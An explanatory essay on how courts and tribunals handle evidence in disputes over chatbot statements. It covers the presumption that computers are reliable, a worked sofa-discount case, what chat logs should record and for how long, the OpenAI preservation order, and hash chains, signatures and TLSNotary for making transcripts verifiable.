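English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. This saves a lot of time, because parties don't have to call an engineer to prove that a simple machine such as a till works. It also puts the burden on whoever challenges a computer record, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) observes that this is often the party who knows least about the system.

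In the Post Office scandal, the accounting software Horizon reported false shortfalls in branch accounts, and courts convicted hundreds of innocent people who ran branches. The branch operators knew the figures were wrong, but the Post Office had the data that could have proved it. A 1984 Act had required prosecutors to show that the computer was operating correctly (Green, 2023, *Computer says guilty*), but Parliament repealed that provision in 1999.

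In January 2025 the UK government asked for views on changing the presumption, but *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) covered only criminal cases. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to abolish the presumption, then withdrew it. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Arbuthnot said he had the impression that the minister intended to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure. He noted that France and Germany are stricter about computer evidence and that their criminal courts still function. A speaker in the debate also asked whether the civil rules, which would apply to a sofa dispute, would change.

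Ministers have resisted abolition mainly because almost every case now involves computer evidence. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* quotes one minister's warning of "unnecessary delays". The objection would be serious if every text message needed an engineer to vouch for it. It is weaker against a rule that requires proof only when someone raises a sensible challenge, which is roughly what Chakrabarti's amendment proposed.

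In a chatbot dispute, the presumption that a computer was working correctly does much more to show that the shop's log is accurate than that the chatbot's statements were true. Logging software that works correctly records the messages that pass through it. A language model can work exactly as its developers intended and still invent a discount code, so the presumption doesn't help a judge decide whether its answer was right. The presumption also doesn't cover what people do to a record afterwards, such as deleting a line.

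American courts have no equivalent presumption, but Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate a log by describing the system that made it and showing that the system produces accurate results. Some lawyers have suggested repealing this provision because it confuses authenticity with reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* cites a warning in a committee memo that repeal could cause problems for simple machine-generated evidence, which would presumably include an ordinary chat log.

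### Small claims, ombudsmen and chargebacks

A dispute over £480 is too small to justify hiring a forensic expert, and it would go to a small-claims court if it went to court at all. In England and Wales, these courts hear most claims up to £10,000, and the strict rules of evidence don't apply. British Columbia's tribunal, which decided Moffatt's case, can also accept evidence that an ordinary court would exclude. Arguments about hearsay therefore matter little, and the judge considers whatever evidence each side has brought.

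In the English small-claims procedure, each side normally has to send only the documents it wants to rely on, so a shop could leave out a chatbot log that hurts its case. But the conversation is usually the customer's personal data, so they can request a copy under data protection law, and the shop generally has a month to provide it. It is better to ask before suing, because if the shop replies that it holds nothing and then produces a log at the hearing, the judge will want to know where it came from.

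Ombudsmen are independent officials who settle complaints without a court, usually at no cost to the customer. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service handles complaints about banks, insurers and other financial firms, including disputes over a bank chatbot's false statement about a fee. It decides what is fair and reasonable and, where the facts are in dispute, what most likely happened. Under its rules, it can consider evidence that a court would exclude. It can also take account of a firm's failure to hand over information it asked for, which puts a bank that can't find its chat records at a disadvantage.

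The Financial Ombudsman Service can't hear a complaint against a furniture shop, but it may hear one about the same dispute if the customer paid by credit card. Under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, the card company shares the seller's liability for breach of contract or misrepresentation on most items priced between £100 and £30,000. The customer can claim from the card company and, if it refuses, complain to the ombudsman. The card company then needs the shop's chatbot log to defend itself. If it pays the claim, it can generally recover the money from the shop.

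A chargeback is a different procedure, run under the rules of card networks such as Visa and Mastercard. The customer's bank asks the shop's bank to return a payment, and the shop gets a few weeks to reply with evidence. If it doesn't reply, it normally loses. Bank employees decide from the documents alone, checking whether they fit one of the network's listed reasons for a refund.

Chargeback works better for some invented statements than for others. A sofa customer who paid £1,200 at a checkout that displayed £1,200 would probably fail, because the receipt matches the charge. A customer whom the chatbot had promised a refund would have a better chance, since card networks recognise claims for refunds that a seller agreed to but never paid, and the transcript could be evidence of the agreement. The networks don't publish these decisions, and English small-claims judgments are seldom published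 either, so there is no good figure for how often customers win with a screenshot of a chatbot conversation.

### The sofa dispute when only the customer has a record

Suppose the customer replied "I'll take it", the chatbot confirmed the sale at £720, and the shop refused to deliver. The customer bought the same sofa elsewhere for £1,200 and is suing in an English small-claims court for the £480 difference. They have a screenshot of the offer and the confirmation. The shop either has no log or doesn't produce one.

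The customer has the burden of proof, so they must convince the judge that their account is more likely than not to be true. The screenshot and their own evidence about the conversation are usually enough if nothing contradicts them. Their case is stronger if they can also show the screenshot on the phone that took it and an email complaining to the shop the same evening. The shop then needs an answer to this evidence, even though the burden of proof stays with the customer.

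Ignoring the claim is the shop's costliest option. If it doesn't respond in time, usually within 14 days, or 28 if it acknowledges the claim first, the customer can ask for a default judgment, which is entered without a judge examining the screenshot.

If the shop appears at the hearing and just denies the conversation, the judge may draw an adverse inference, as the tribunal did when Air Canada held back evidence of its fares. In Royal Mail Group v Efobi (2021), the UK Supreme Court treated inferences from missing witnesses as a matter of common sense. Relevant considerations include whether the witness was available and what they could have said. The same approach suits missing logs, where it matters why the shop hasn't produced them.

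Suppose a judge is 40% confident that the screenshot is genuine, and thinks a shop with a log would withhold it 70% of the time if the log confirmed the discount but only 10% of the time if the log disproved it. If the shop withholds the log, the judge's confidence should rise to (0.4 × 0.7) ÷ (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1), or about 82%, and the shop loses a case it was winning. If the shop can show that it never kept logs, the missing log isn't evidence either way and the figure stays at 40%.

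Having no log helps the shop only against weak claims. If the judge starts out thinking there is a 60% chance that the customer's account is true, a shop without a log loses, because it has nothing to bring that figure down. It can show that its real codes have eight digits while the one in the picture has six, but a code invented by the chatbot might well have the wrong format too. A shop that deleted the log after receiving the complaint is in the worst position, since the obvious explanation is that the log supported the customer's account.

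The shop could also accept that the screenshot is genuine and argue that no contract existed, or that the customer must have known the price was a mistake. It should choose early, because the judge will be less sympathetic to its other arguments if it spends two months calling the customer a forger and then admits the conversation took place.

### The sofa dispute when the log contradicts the screenshot

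Suppose the customer has the same screenshot, but the shop produces its log. According to the log, the customer asked about discounts at 8.14 p.m. and the chatbot answered that it couldn't offer any. The log contains no code, no "I'll take it" and no confirmation.

The shop benefits from the presumption that its computers were working, so it isn't enough for the customer to say that software sometimes fails. They would need a specific reason to doubt the shop's log, such as a gap in the message numbers or a second conversation that evening that the shop didn't search for. They could also ask whether the vendor holds its own copy of the log. A matching copy would strongly support the shop's version, because the vendor would have had to make the same error or join in the deception.

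The judge shouldn't accept the log just because it looks more technical than a phone picture. The log is a text file that the shop controls, and the shop stands to gain £480 from what it contains. The defendants in the Post Office cases faced similar records. The log deserves more weight if the shop handed it over in full soon after the first complaint, with someone to explain how the system creates it and who can change it. It deserves less if it appeared a week before the hearing as a few lines pasted into a Word document.

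Other evidence may settle whether the log is complete. If the customer emailed the shop at 8.30 p.m. quoting the code, and staff replied that the chatbot "sometimes does this", the log is probably incomplete. The log looks much more believable if the customer first mentioned the code three weeks later, after newspapers had reported a similar story.

The log might instead confirm the code but also show that, just above the part in the screenshot, the chatbot said staff had to approve any discount. The screenshot would then be genuine, but the customer could still lose because the offer they accepted depended on approval that nobody had given. Accusing this customer of forgery would be a mistake, and producing the line missing from the screenshot is enough.

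A customer who forged the screenshot risks more than losing the £480. Small-claims courts rarely make the loser pay the winner's legal costs, but they can when someone behaves unreasonably, and knowingly making a false statement in a claim can be contempt of court. Judges therefore examine an accusation of forgery carefully, though the standard of proof is the same as in any other civil case. They often don't have to decide whether the screenshot was forged, because if they can't tell which of the two records is more likely to be accurate, the customer has not proved the claim and the shop pays nothing.

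## What records to keep, and for how long

The shop in the sofa dispute can produce a useful log only if it decided, when it set up the chatbot, what to record. Engineers usually collect data on how well a chatbot runs, but that data answers few of a judge's questions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical insurer whose AI assistant wrongly told a claims officer that a policy covered damage from a burst water heater. The insurer's operating data shows that the request took 1.8 seconds and used 3,100 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). But when the policyholder disputes the claim, the insurer needs to know whether the model's input included the exclusion clause and which system prompt was in force.

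### What the log should contain

A short record of the sofa shop's disputed reply might look like this.

| Item | Sofa shop's entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words and time | 3 November 2026, 20:14:07 GMT: "Use code SOFA40 today and this sofa is yours for £720" | What did the chatbot say, and when? |
| Rest of the conversation | Nine messages in full; the one before the offer asks about discounts | Did the customer ask or steer? |
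| Model version | Vendor's model 5.1, October build | Which system wrote the reply? |
| System prompt | Version 14, including "Never offer discounts" | What did the shop intend? |
| Retrieved documents | Price list of 3 November (£1,200); delivery page, version 7 | Did the model have the right information? |
| Tool calls | None | Did the chatbot do anything besides talk? |
| On-screen notice | Version 3, above the text box: "Staff must confirm any discount" | What warning could the customer see? |
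| Handover to staff | None offered; customer emailed at 20:31 | When could a person have corrected the error? |
| Later corrections | 4 November, 09:40: new filter for unknown codes | How quickly did the shop act? |

The customer can use this record to prove that the chatbot offered £720 in reply to an ordinary question, and the shop can use the system prompt in it to support a defence of mistake.

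The order of events can decide the case, because the customer's claim to a contract is stronger if they accepted the offer before the code failed. If they typed "I'll take it" at 20:15 and the checkout rejected the code at 20:16, the chat log and the checkout need to use the same clock to show which came first. The log should also state its time zone. Many systems record universal time, which is an hour behind British time in summer, so a genuine screenshot could appear to contradict the log.

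Keeping the documents a chatbot retrieved helps to divide the blame between deployer and vendor. Darapaneni and colleagues attribute a wrong answer to the documents or the search if the retrieved passages lacked the information needed for a correct one, and to the model if the passages had that information but the reply contradicted them. This rule found the right cause for 91% of 600 simulated wrong answers in which they had planted the causes. Real errors will be harder to diagnose, partly because another fallible model usually has to do the scoring. But a shop that has kept the passages can at least tell whether its price list was out of date. It doesn't need to copy the price list into every record if it stores the version number there and keeps every version.

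Some deployers save money by storing an answer and reusing it when another customer asks nearly the same question. The log should mark reused answers, because one false answer may have gone to hundreds of people.

Ivy Liang advises AI companies to keep dated versions of their on-screen warnings and terms, along with records of incidents. The company in the Hangzhou case relied on its warnings, and Air Canada lost an argument because it never produced its tariff. A company that can't show what its chat window looked like on the day of a conversation will struggle to prove that the customer saw a warning.

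Recording corrections carries some risk, because the Hamm court treated a correction as proof of control. But without a record, the shop can't prove that it fixed the error the next morning.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, such as AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or sorts job applications. The sofa chatbot is not one of them. Three articles apply to systems that are:

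- The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 19 covers the provider, the Act's term for a company that develops a system or launches one under its own name. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the duty as keeping the logs under the provider's control for an appropriate period of at least six months.
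- Article 26(6) puts the same six-month minimum on deployers, as appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* explains.

A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A bank that has a vendor build a lending chatbot and launches it under the bank's own name could be both provider and deployer.

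Even a high-risk chatbot's logs could comply with Article 12 and still be of little use in a dispute. The article requires logging of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it doesn't mention the exact words of a conversation. It sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people from biometric data. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* notes a more helpful requirement, that providers must explain to deployers how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

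Financial firms' record-keeping duties are older and last longer. American brokers must keep communications about their business for three years. British investment firms must keep messages and recorded calls about client orders for five years, or seven if the regulator asks. These rules depend on what a message is about, so they very likely cover a chatbot's message to a client about an order, even though regulators wrote them with human staff in mind.

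### What happens if a company withholds its logs

In larger civil cases, courts can make a deployer hand over logs that damage its own case. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, if an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise.

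The Directive covers few of the disputes in which people rely on a chatbot's statement. It compensates individuals for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they don't use professionally. It wouldn't cover the sofa customer's £480 or Jake Moffatt's air fare, which are purely financial losses, or the business data that Jer Crane's company lost.

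Someone injured by a health chatbot's bad advice would have a better chance. They might still have to argue about what was defective, because the Directive's preamble says that information is not a product. The chatbot's maker could claim that its software worked and only the information was wrong. The injured person could reply that the software's whole purpose was to produce reliable health information. Courts have not yet settled this point, and a maker that withheld its logs while arguing it would take a considerable risk.

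### Reasons to keep less

The EU and UK versions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) require organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Chat logs make this difficult because customers volunteer details that nobody asked for. Someone asking about a late sofa delivery may mention a divorce or a bad back.

Customers can request a copy of their data, so a customer who sues a shop can also obtain the log the shop keeps to defend itself. Customers can ask the shop to delete their data too, but the shop can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim. Darapaneni and colleagues warn that deployers who log everything for debugging and keep it indefinitely may later be ordered by a court to produce those logs.

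One proposed compromise is to keep details of every request, such as times, versions and document numbers, but replace most of the text with a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if even one character does. The deployer would keep the full text only of requests that the system refused or sent for review, and of replies that someone had stored, passed on or relied on.

This suits the insurer, because a claims officer who relies on a reply will normally write it in the claim file. It suits a shop much less well, because the shop can't see a customer deciding to trust the chatbot. When the customer complains, the shop might have only hashes. It could use them to check an exact copy of the transcript, but a single extra space would make the check fail, and the shop could not recover a line that the customer had left out.

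American deployers must also consider wiretapping laws. California's dates from 1967 and lets people claim $5,000 per violation without proving any loss, so 2,000 unlawfully recorded conversations could in theory lead to $10 million in claims. A company that takes part in a conversation is not normally eavesdropping on it, so claimants often argue that the chatbot's vendor was the eavesdropper and that the deployer helped it.

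Judges disagree about when a vendor's access to customer conversations supports a legal claim. In Ambriz v. Google (2025), a federal judge let a claim over Google's customer-service call AI continue because Google allegedly could use the calls for its own purposes, such as training models. Other judges have likened a vendor that only stores conversations for its client to a tape recorder. A deployer can reduce the risk by telling customers about the recording and the vendor before the first message, getting their consent, and forbidding the vendor to use the conversations for its own purposes.

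### The OpenAI preservation order

For four and a half months in 2025, a court stopped OpenAI from deleting chats that its users had asked it to delete. The order came in the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought over ChatGPT.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. After 30 days, it also removes inputs and outputs from the logs of its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. The New York Times asked OpenAI in January 2024 to keep ChatGPT's outputs. A year later the publishers asked for a court order, and OpenAI replied that it could not preserve only the chats that mentioned their articles.

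On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ...". She wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). The order covered consumer and small-team ChatGPT accounts and most API use, but not ChatGPT's enterprise and education versions or API customers whose contracts say OpenAI never stores their data.

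OpenAI objected on 3 June, arguing in its filing, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. Judge Sidney Stein rejected the challenge on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright. That is a sensible reason to keep a sample of deleted chats, but a weaker reason to keep all of them, because most people who delete chats are not infringing newspapers' copyright.

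The two sides negotiated an end to the order. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, ended OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already preserved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to 89 web domains that the publishers had listed. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the stored data.

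The parties still disagree about whether OpenAI obeyed the order. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting billions of conversations, some of them after the order (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that more than a million of the 20 million chats chosen as evidence disappeared before OpenAI handed the sample over, and that OpenAI had to substitute others. They also want the court to find that the logs would have shown systematic copying of their articles. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). As of 2 November, the main copyright questions were still awaiting a ruling, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

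The publishers allege that OpenAI searched its API logs for the examples in the newspaper's complaint soon after the lawsuit began, while telling the court that it could not search its logs for the publishers' material. If a smaller company can quickly find a customer's conversation when the log helps its case, a judge is unlikely to believe that it can't find others.

*New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan) recommends building systems that can pause deletion for a particular user, region or product. A court is very unlikely to make a furniture shop keep every chat over a £480 dispute, but the shop should stop deleting relevant records once a claim looks likely. It therefore needs at least a way to exempt a single conversation from automatic deletion.

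A company could avoid these problems by storing nothing, and the order did not affect API customers with no-storage contracts. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer, who argued that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data. His criticism is fair for a general chatbot that people talk to about their private lives. A shop that makes offers through its chatbot has a better reason to keep a record of them, and its customers may need that record if they have lost their own copy.

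### How long to keep a conversation

The main reason to keep a conversation is that somebody might sue over it, so the natural starting point for deciding how long to keep it is the limitation period, the time the law allows for starting a claim.

In England, customers generally have six years from the breach to sue over a contract. Suppose the sofa shop's chatbot makes its offer on 3 November 2026 and the shop refuses to deliver two days later. The customer can start a claim as late as 5 November 2032, and may then have four months to serve it on the shop. The shop could therefore first hear of the claim in March 2033, six years and four months after the conversation. If it keeps chat logs for six and a half years, it will still have time to find the relevant one.

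British Columbia allows two years to file most claims, starting when the claimant discovers the problem or should have discovered it, with an outer limit of 15 years. Moffatt used Air Canada's chatbot on 11 November 2022, and a representative admitted the error on 8 February 2023. If the two years had started with that admission, Moffatt could have filed a claim almost 27 months after the chat. An airline that deleted chats after two years would no longer have had the conversation to check. Keeping chats for two and a half years would have been enough here, but not for a customer who reasonably discovers the error much later. Keeping every chat for 15 years to cover those few cases would be hard to justify.

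A shop could use these periods in a schedule like the following.

| Record | England | British Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about prices, refunds, policies or promises | 6½ years | 2½ years |
| Other conversations | 1 year | 1 year |
| Conversations in a complaint or claim | Until the dispute and any appeal end, if later | Same |
| Old system prompts, notices and price lists | As long as any stored conversation that used them | Same |

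Neither legal system sets the one-year period. It allows time for late complaints and card disputes, but a shop that receives most of its complaints within a month could reasonably choose six months.

The weak point of the schedule is sorting the conversations. A search for pound signs, percentages and the word "code" would find the sofa offer but miss the Cursor chatbot's "one device per subscription". A language model doing the sorting would make mistakes too. Keeping everything would cost little, since 50,000 conversations a month, at about 5,000 characters each, would take up roughly 20 gigabytes over six and a half years, which fits on a phone.

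Privacy is the stronger objection to keeping every conversation. If a furniture shop's chatbot has 50,000 conversations a month and makes unauthorised commitments in five, the shop would be storing the other 49,995 for years in case one of them matters. Sorting the conversations and keeping only the relevant ones long-term is the better choice for the shop, even though it will occasionally lose a record it needed. A bank or insurer has a stronger case for keeping everything, in an archive that only complaints and legal staff can open, because its customers may discover an error years later and lose far more.

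Companies that make health chatbots need to keep records for longer, because the Product Liability Directive gives injured people three years to bring a claim from when they learn of the harm, the defect and the company responsible. Their rights generally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

Logs from before a repair are especially worth keeping, because they are the best record of what the old version told people. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to prevent copying of protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A shop that deletes its old logs when it installs a new model also loses the evidence that most customers got correct answers.

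### Full transcripts or redacted ones

Redaction, the removal of sensitive details, can protect people's privacy in stored conversations, but it can easily remove evidence too. When OpenAI handed over its 20 million chats in December 2025, an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, or about a thousand per chat. Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions five weeks later, but the publishers complained that it still hid some of their own names and web domains, which they needed for their searches.

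Redaction can remove details needed to understand a conversation. A shop's filter that masks anything resembling an account number might also mask a discount code. Removing family details from Moffatt's conversation would delete the grandmother's death, which was the reason for asking about bereavement fares.

It is safer to remove card numbers and passwords as customers type them, since few disputes depend on those details, and to store the rest in full with tight limits on who can read it. The shop can then make a redacted copy when it has to show the conversation to an outsider. If the other side thinks a redaction hides something relevant, a judge can look at the original, which isn't possible if the shop stored only the redacted version.

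### What to agree with the vendor

The vendor often runs the software and holds the logs, while the deployer gets the complaint. After the $1 Chevrolet offer, the vendor, Fullpath, told reporters what its logs showed. A dealer in that position needs the same logs, especially if it plans to blame the vendor.

The vendor may rent its model from another company. If that company has a limit like OpenAI's 30 days for API logs, it may have nothing left when a customer complains in the sixth week. A company with an enterprise account also cannot assume that OpenAI will produce its records, because according to the publishers' filing, OpenAI told the court that it did not control enterprise logs. OpenAI's page says that each enterprise customer's administrators decide how long to keep content.

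The simplest protection is for the deployer to receive its own copy of every conversation each day. The contract should also settle these points:

- **Contents.** The copy includes every item the log needs, with the retrieved passages and exact model version, and a written explanation of each field.
- **Form.** The vendor supplies the original data in a format that ordinary software can search, not screenshots or a summary.
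- **Speed.** The vendor pauses deletion within one working day of a request and supplies a named conversation within five.
- **Use.** The vendor doesn't train models on the conversations or use them for any other purpose of its own.
- **Ending.** The vendor returns all the logs before it deletes them, including when the contract ends because the vendor has gone out of business.

Five working days is a reasonable limit because an English defendant usually has 14 days to respond to a claim, and the shop needs time to read the log and decide whether to pay. It also leaves time to answer a customer's data request within a month. The GDPR requires vendors that handle personal data on a deployer's behalf to help with such requests, and to return or delete the data when the service ends. It sets no deadline in days for either.

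A small shop may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. It can still download its conversations every week if the product allows this, or choose another vendor if it doesn't. Before relying on any of these arrangements, the shop should ask the vendor for the complete record of a conversation from seven months ago and note how long it takes to arrive.

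## How to make transcripts and discount codes checkable

Even if the sofa shop has kept its chatbot log for six years, the log is a text file that the shop could have edited. Standard cryptographic tools let the shop prove that it didn't, and let customers prove what the chatbot told them without relying on a screenshot. To control the discounts themselves, which these tools don't affect, the shop has to stop letting the chatbot issue codes.

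### Hashing and chaining the messages

The shop first computes a hash of each message, a short code that changes if the text does. The usual method, SHA-256, turns text of any length into 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash. The hash should cover the time and sender as well as the words, so that nobody can alter the record of when a message was sent or who sent it without changing the hash.

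The shop includes each message's hash in the calculation for the next one. This links the messages in a chain that can reveal when a whole message is missing, which separate hashes would not. *NovaFabric* (2026) credits this idea to the researchers Haber and Stornetta, who used it to time-stamp documents.

Suppose the sofa conversation had only three messages. The hashes here are invented and cut to four characters.

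| Message | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, 20:13: "Any discounts on this sofa?" | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Chatbot, 20:14: "Use code SOFA40 today and this sofa is yours for £720" | b94a | 03df |
| Customer, 20:15: "I'll take it" | e258 | 9a71 |

Months later, someone at the shop changes £720 to £1,160, so that SOFA40 seems to mean £40 off. The second message now produces the hash 03df, but the log still lists b94a, so anyone who repeats the calculation will notice the mismatch. If the editor replaces b94a with 03df, the third hash no longer matches, because the shop calculated e258 partly from b94a. The editor can then change e258 to 9a71, which makes the chain consistent again and leaves no sign of the change in the log. The chain therefore protects the customer only if somebody outside the shop knows that the last hash used to be e258.

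### Signing the last hash and sending it to an outsider

The shop digitally signs the last hash with a secret key and publishes the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. Under the standard definition in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025), people without the secret key cannot forge a valid signature on something the signer hasn't signed. A customer who edits the transcript in a browser therefore can't produce a valid signature for the altered text.

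The shop can still cheat, because it holds the secret key and can sign 9a71 as easily as e258. To rule that out, the shop has to send the hash to an outsider, such as a time-stamping authority, soon after the conversation. The authority adds the date and time to the hash and signs both, without seeing the conversation. Under EU law, a timestamp from an officially qualified provider is presumed to be accurate.

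The shop could instead use a public append-only log, where anyone can check that nobody has changed or removed earlier entries. Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates websites use to identify themselves, works this way. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that if an organisation runs such a log itself, everyone else still has to trust the organisation.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested what each of these layers adds by tampering with simulated logs of 10,000 agent actions at ten different positions. A hash chain alone revealed edits at nine positions but missed those to the last entry, which has no later entry to check it against. In the sofa log, that entry is "I'll take it", the words that may have completed the contract. Hashing the entries again in batches revealed edits to the last entry too. But only hashes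 stored outside the system could expose an operator who kept two complete versions of the log and showed a different one to each side.

They stored those hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. They estimated that 100,000 actions would cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a network that runs on top of it. They think a blockchain is worth using when the two sides have not agreed on a neutral third party. A furniture shop probably doesn't need one, since a judge is likely to trust an established time-stamping authority that neither side controls.

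The shop doesn't need a separate timestamp for every conversation either. It can combine the last hashes of many conversations in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until only one hash remains to be timestamped. Cryptographers call this a Merkle tree. A shop with 50,000 conversations a month has about 1,700 a day. To prove that the sofa conversation was among them, it has to produce only 11 other hashes, without revealing anyone else's chat. But a daily timestamp would leave the shop hours in which to alter the conversation after the customer's complaint arrived at 20:31. If the shop sent a hash every ten minutes, the outsider would already have had one covering the conversation when the complaint arrived.

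None of this proves the log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, because it covered only what the software had written. A second log, kept outside the software, flagged all 28. To prove there was no other conversation that evening, a shop needs a similar outside record, such as the vendor's copy.

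The chain also has to remain checkable after the shop erases old conversations, which it will do for most of them after a year. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that makes this possible by erasing the text of old entries but keeping their hashes. However, *AEX* (Guan, 2026), a proposal for signing AI replies, points out that people can work out a short text, such as "I'll take it", from its hash by trying likely candidates. The shop can prevent this by adding a long random number to each message before hashing it, and deleting the number along with the text.

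Signatures can also become unsafe over time. EthSystems' *zk-TLS* warns that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge a common type of signature, and advises organisations to plan to recertify long-lived records. That could affect a shop that keeps its price conversations for six and a half years.

### What the customer can keep

The simplest protection for a customer is a signed copy of the whole conversation, which the shop emails when the chat ends. It should contain the last hash and a reference number. A reference number alone helps staff find the conversation, but it's useless if the shop has lost or altered the record. The customer can use the signed copy to show exactly what changed. Most customers will never check the signature, and they only need to keep the email, as long as someone else can check the signature with publicly available software.

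Signed copies help the shop too. If a customer posts the sofa offer online and a hundred people arrive with copies of it, staff can ask for the reference number and see that it belongs to one customer's conversation. Staff shouldn't turn away everyone without a signed copy, because honest customers delete emails, but can search the log for their conversations instead.

In *VCT*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a more ambitious version for general chatbots. They point out that a shared chat link often leads to a page the service can change. In their system, the user's device and the company's server both sign the state of the user's whole account after each change. Unlike a simple chain, this works even when users edit an old question or ask for a new answer, because the system keeps each version as a separate branch.

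Users of the system can also share selected messages with both signatures attached. The recipient can check that those messages are genuine, but the user chose which ones to share, so a judge should still ask for the whole conversation.

A customer can use TLSNotary to prove what a website sent them without the website's cooperation. Browsers connect to websites using TLS, a protocol that stops outsiders from reading or changing the data. According to TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions*, TLS gives users no proof they can show to others, because the user's computer and the website share the secret key that authenticates the data. A customer could therefore write a false reply and authenticate it as if the website had sent it. TLSNotary splits the customer's copy of the key between the customer and a verifier, a third party who takes part in the connection while it is happening. The customer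 can't fake a reply without the verifier's part of the key, and the verifier sees only what the customer chooses to reveal.

In TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026), proving a short request and reply from a web browser took 4.8 seconds over fibre and 15.5 seconds over cable. A faster mode, in which the verifier relays the traffic, took 2 seconds or less, but TLSNotary recommends the slower mode when the stakes are high and the user might cheat, as in most lawsuits. Replies also take longer as a conversation grows, because each request sends the whole conversation again. *VET Your Agent* (2025) used TLSNotary on direct connections to AI models, and the first reply from Claude Haiku 4.5 took 2.5 seconds, up from 1.8 without it. By the 32nd message, a reply took 6.6 seconds.

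Few sofa customers would have TLSNotary running, because they would need to start it before they knew there would be a dispute. They could use it afterwards if the shop's website still showed the conversation, but that would prove only what the site showed at that later date. TLSNotary suits investigators like Pennsylvania's much better, since they plan their conversations in advance.

The court also has to trust the verifier, because a customer and a dishonest verifier could together certify a conversation that never took place. The project used to host a public service for this, but it has shut down, according to TLSNotary's *Notary Server (Deprecated)*. The software reached its first beta version only in November 2026. It works with TLS 1.2 but not the newer 1.3, and the project's roadmap, PSE's *TLSNotary*, lists work on 1.3 as paused. The proof identifies the website that sent the data,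 so if the chat window gets its text from the vendor's servers, the customer still has to connect the vendor to the shop.

### Signed replies in use and on paper

Some AI companies already sign part of what their models write. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs the reasoning that Claude produces before an answer, and Google does something similar for Gemini. When a customer's software sends the reasoning back in a later request, the company can check that nobody has altered it. Outsiders can't check these signatures, so they don't help a judge. *Beyond Training* estimates that a regulator could get other companies to adopt such signatures within 6 to 12 months, but says a version anyone can verify still needs a technical specification.

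Guan's proposal would let outsiders check ordinary replies. The service would sign a statement linking a reply to its request, and any other software that changed the reply on its way to the user would sign a record of the change. This would matter to a shop that filters its chatbot's answers, because the dispute is about the words the customer saw, not the model's first draft.

Other research on signing covers less of what a customer needs. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) proposes signing the commands that a model sends to tools, and deliberately leaves the prose unsigned. That would protect an agent's user from altered commands, but it wouldn't cover a promise such as "this sofa is yours for £720". *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) shows how to identify a model from a mathematical pattern in its output. The method needs the probabilities that the model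 assigns to words, which most commercial services don't release and a chat transcript doesn't contain.

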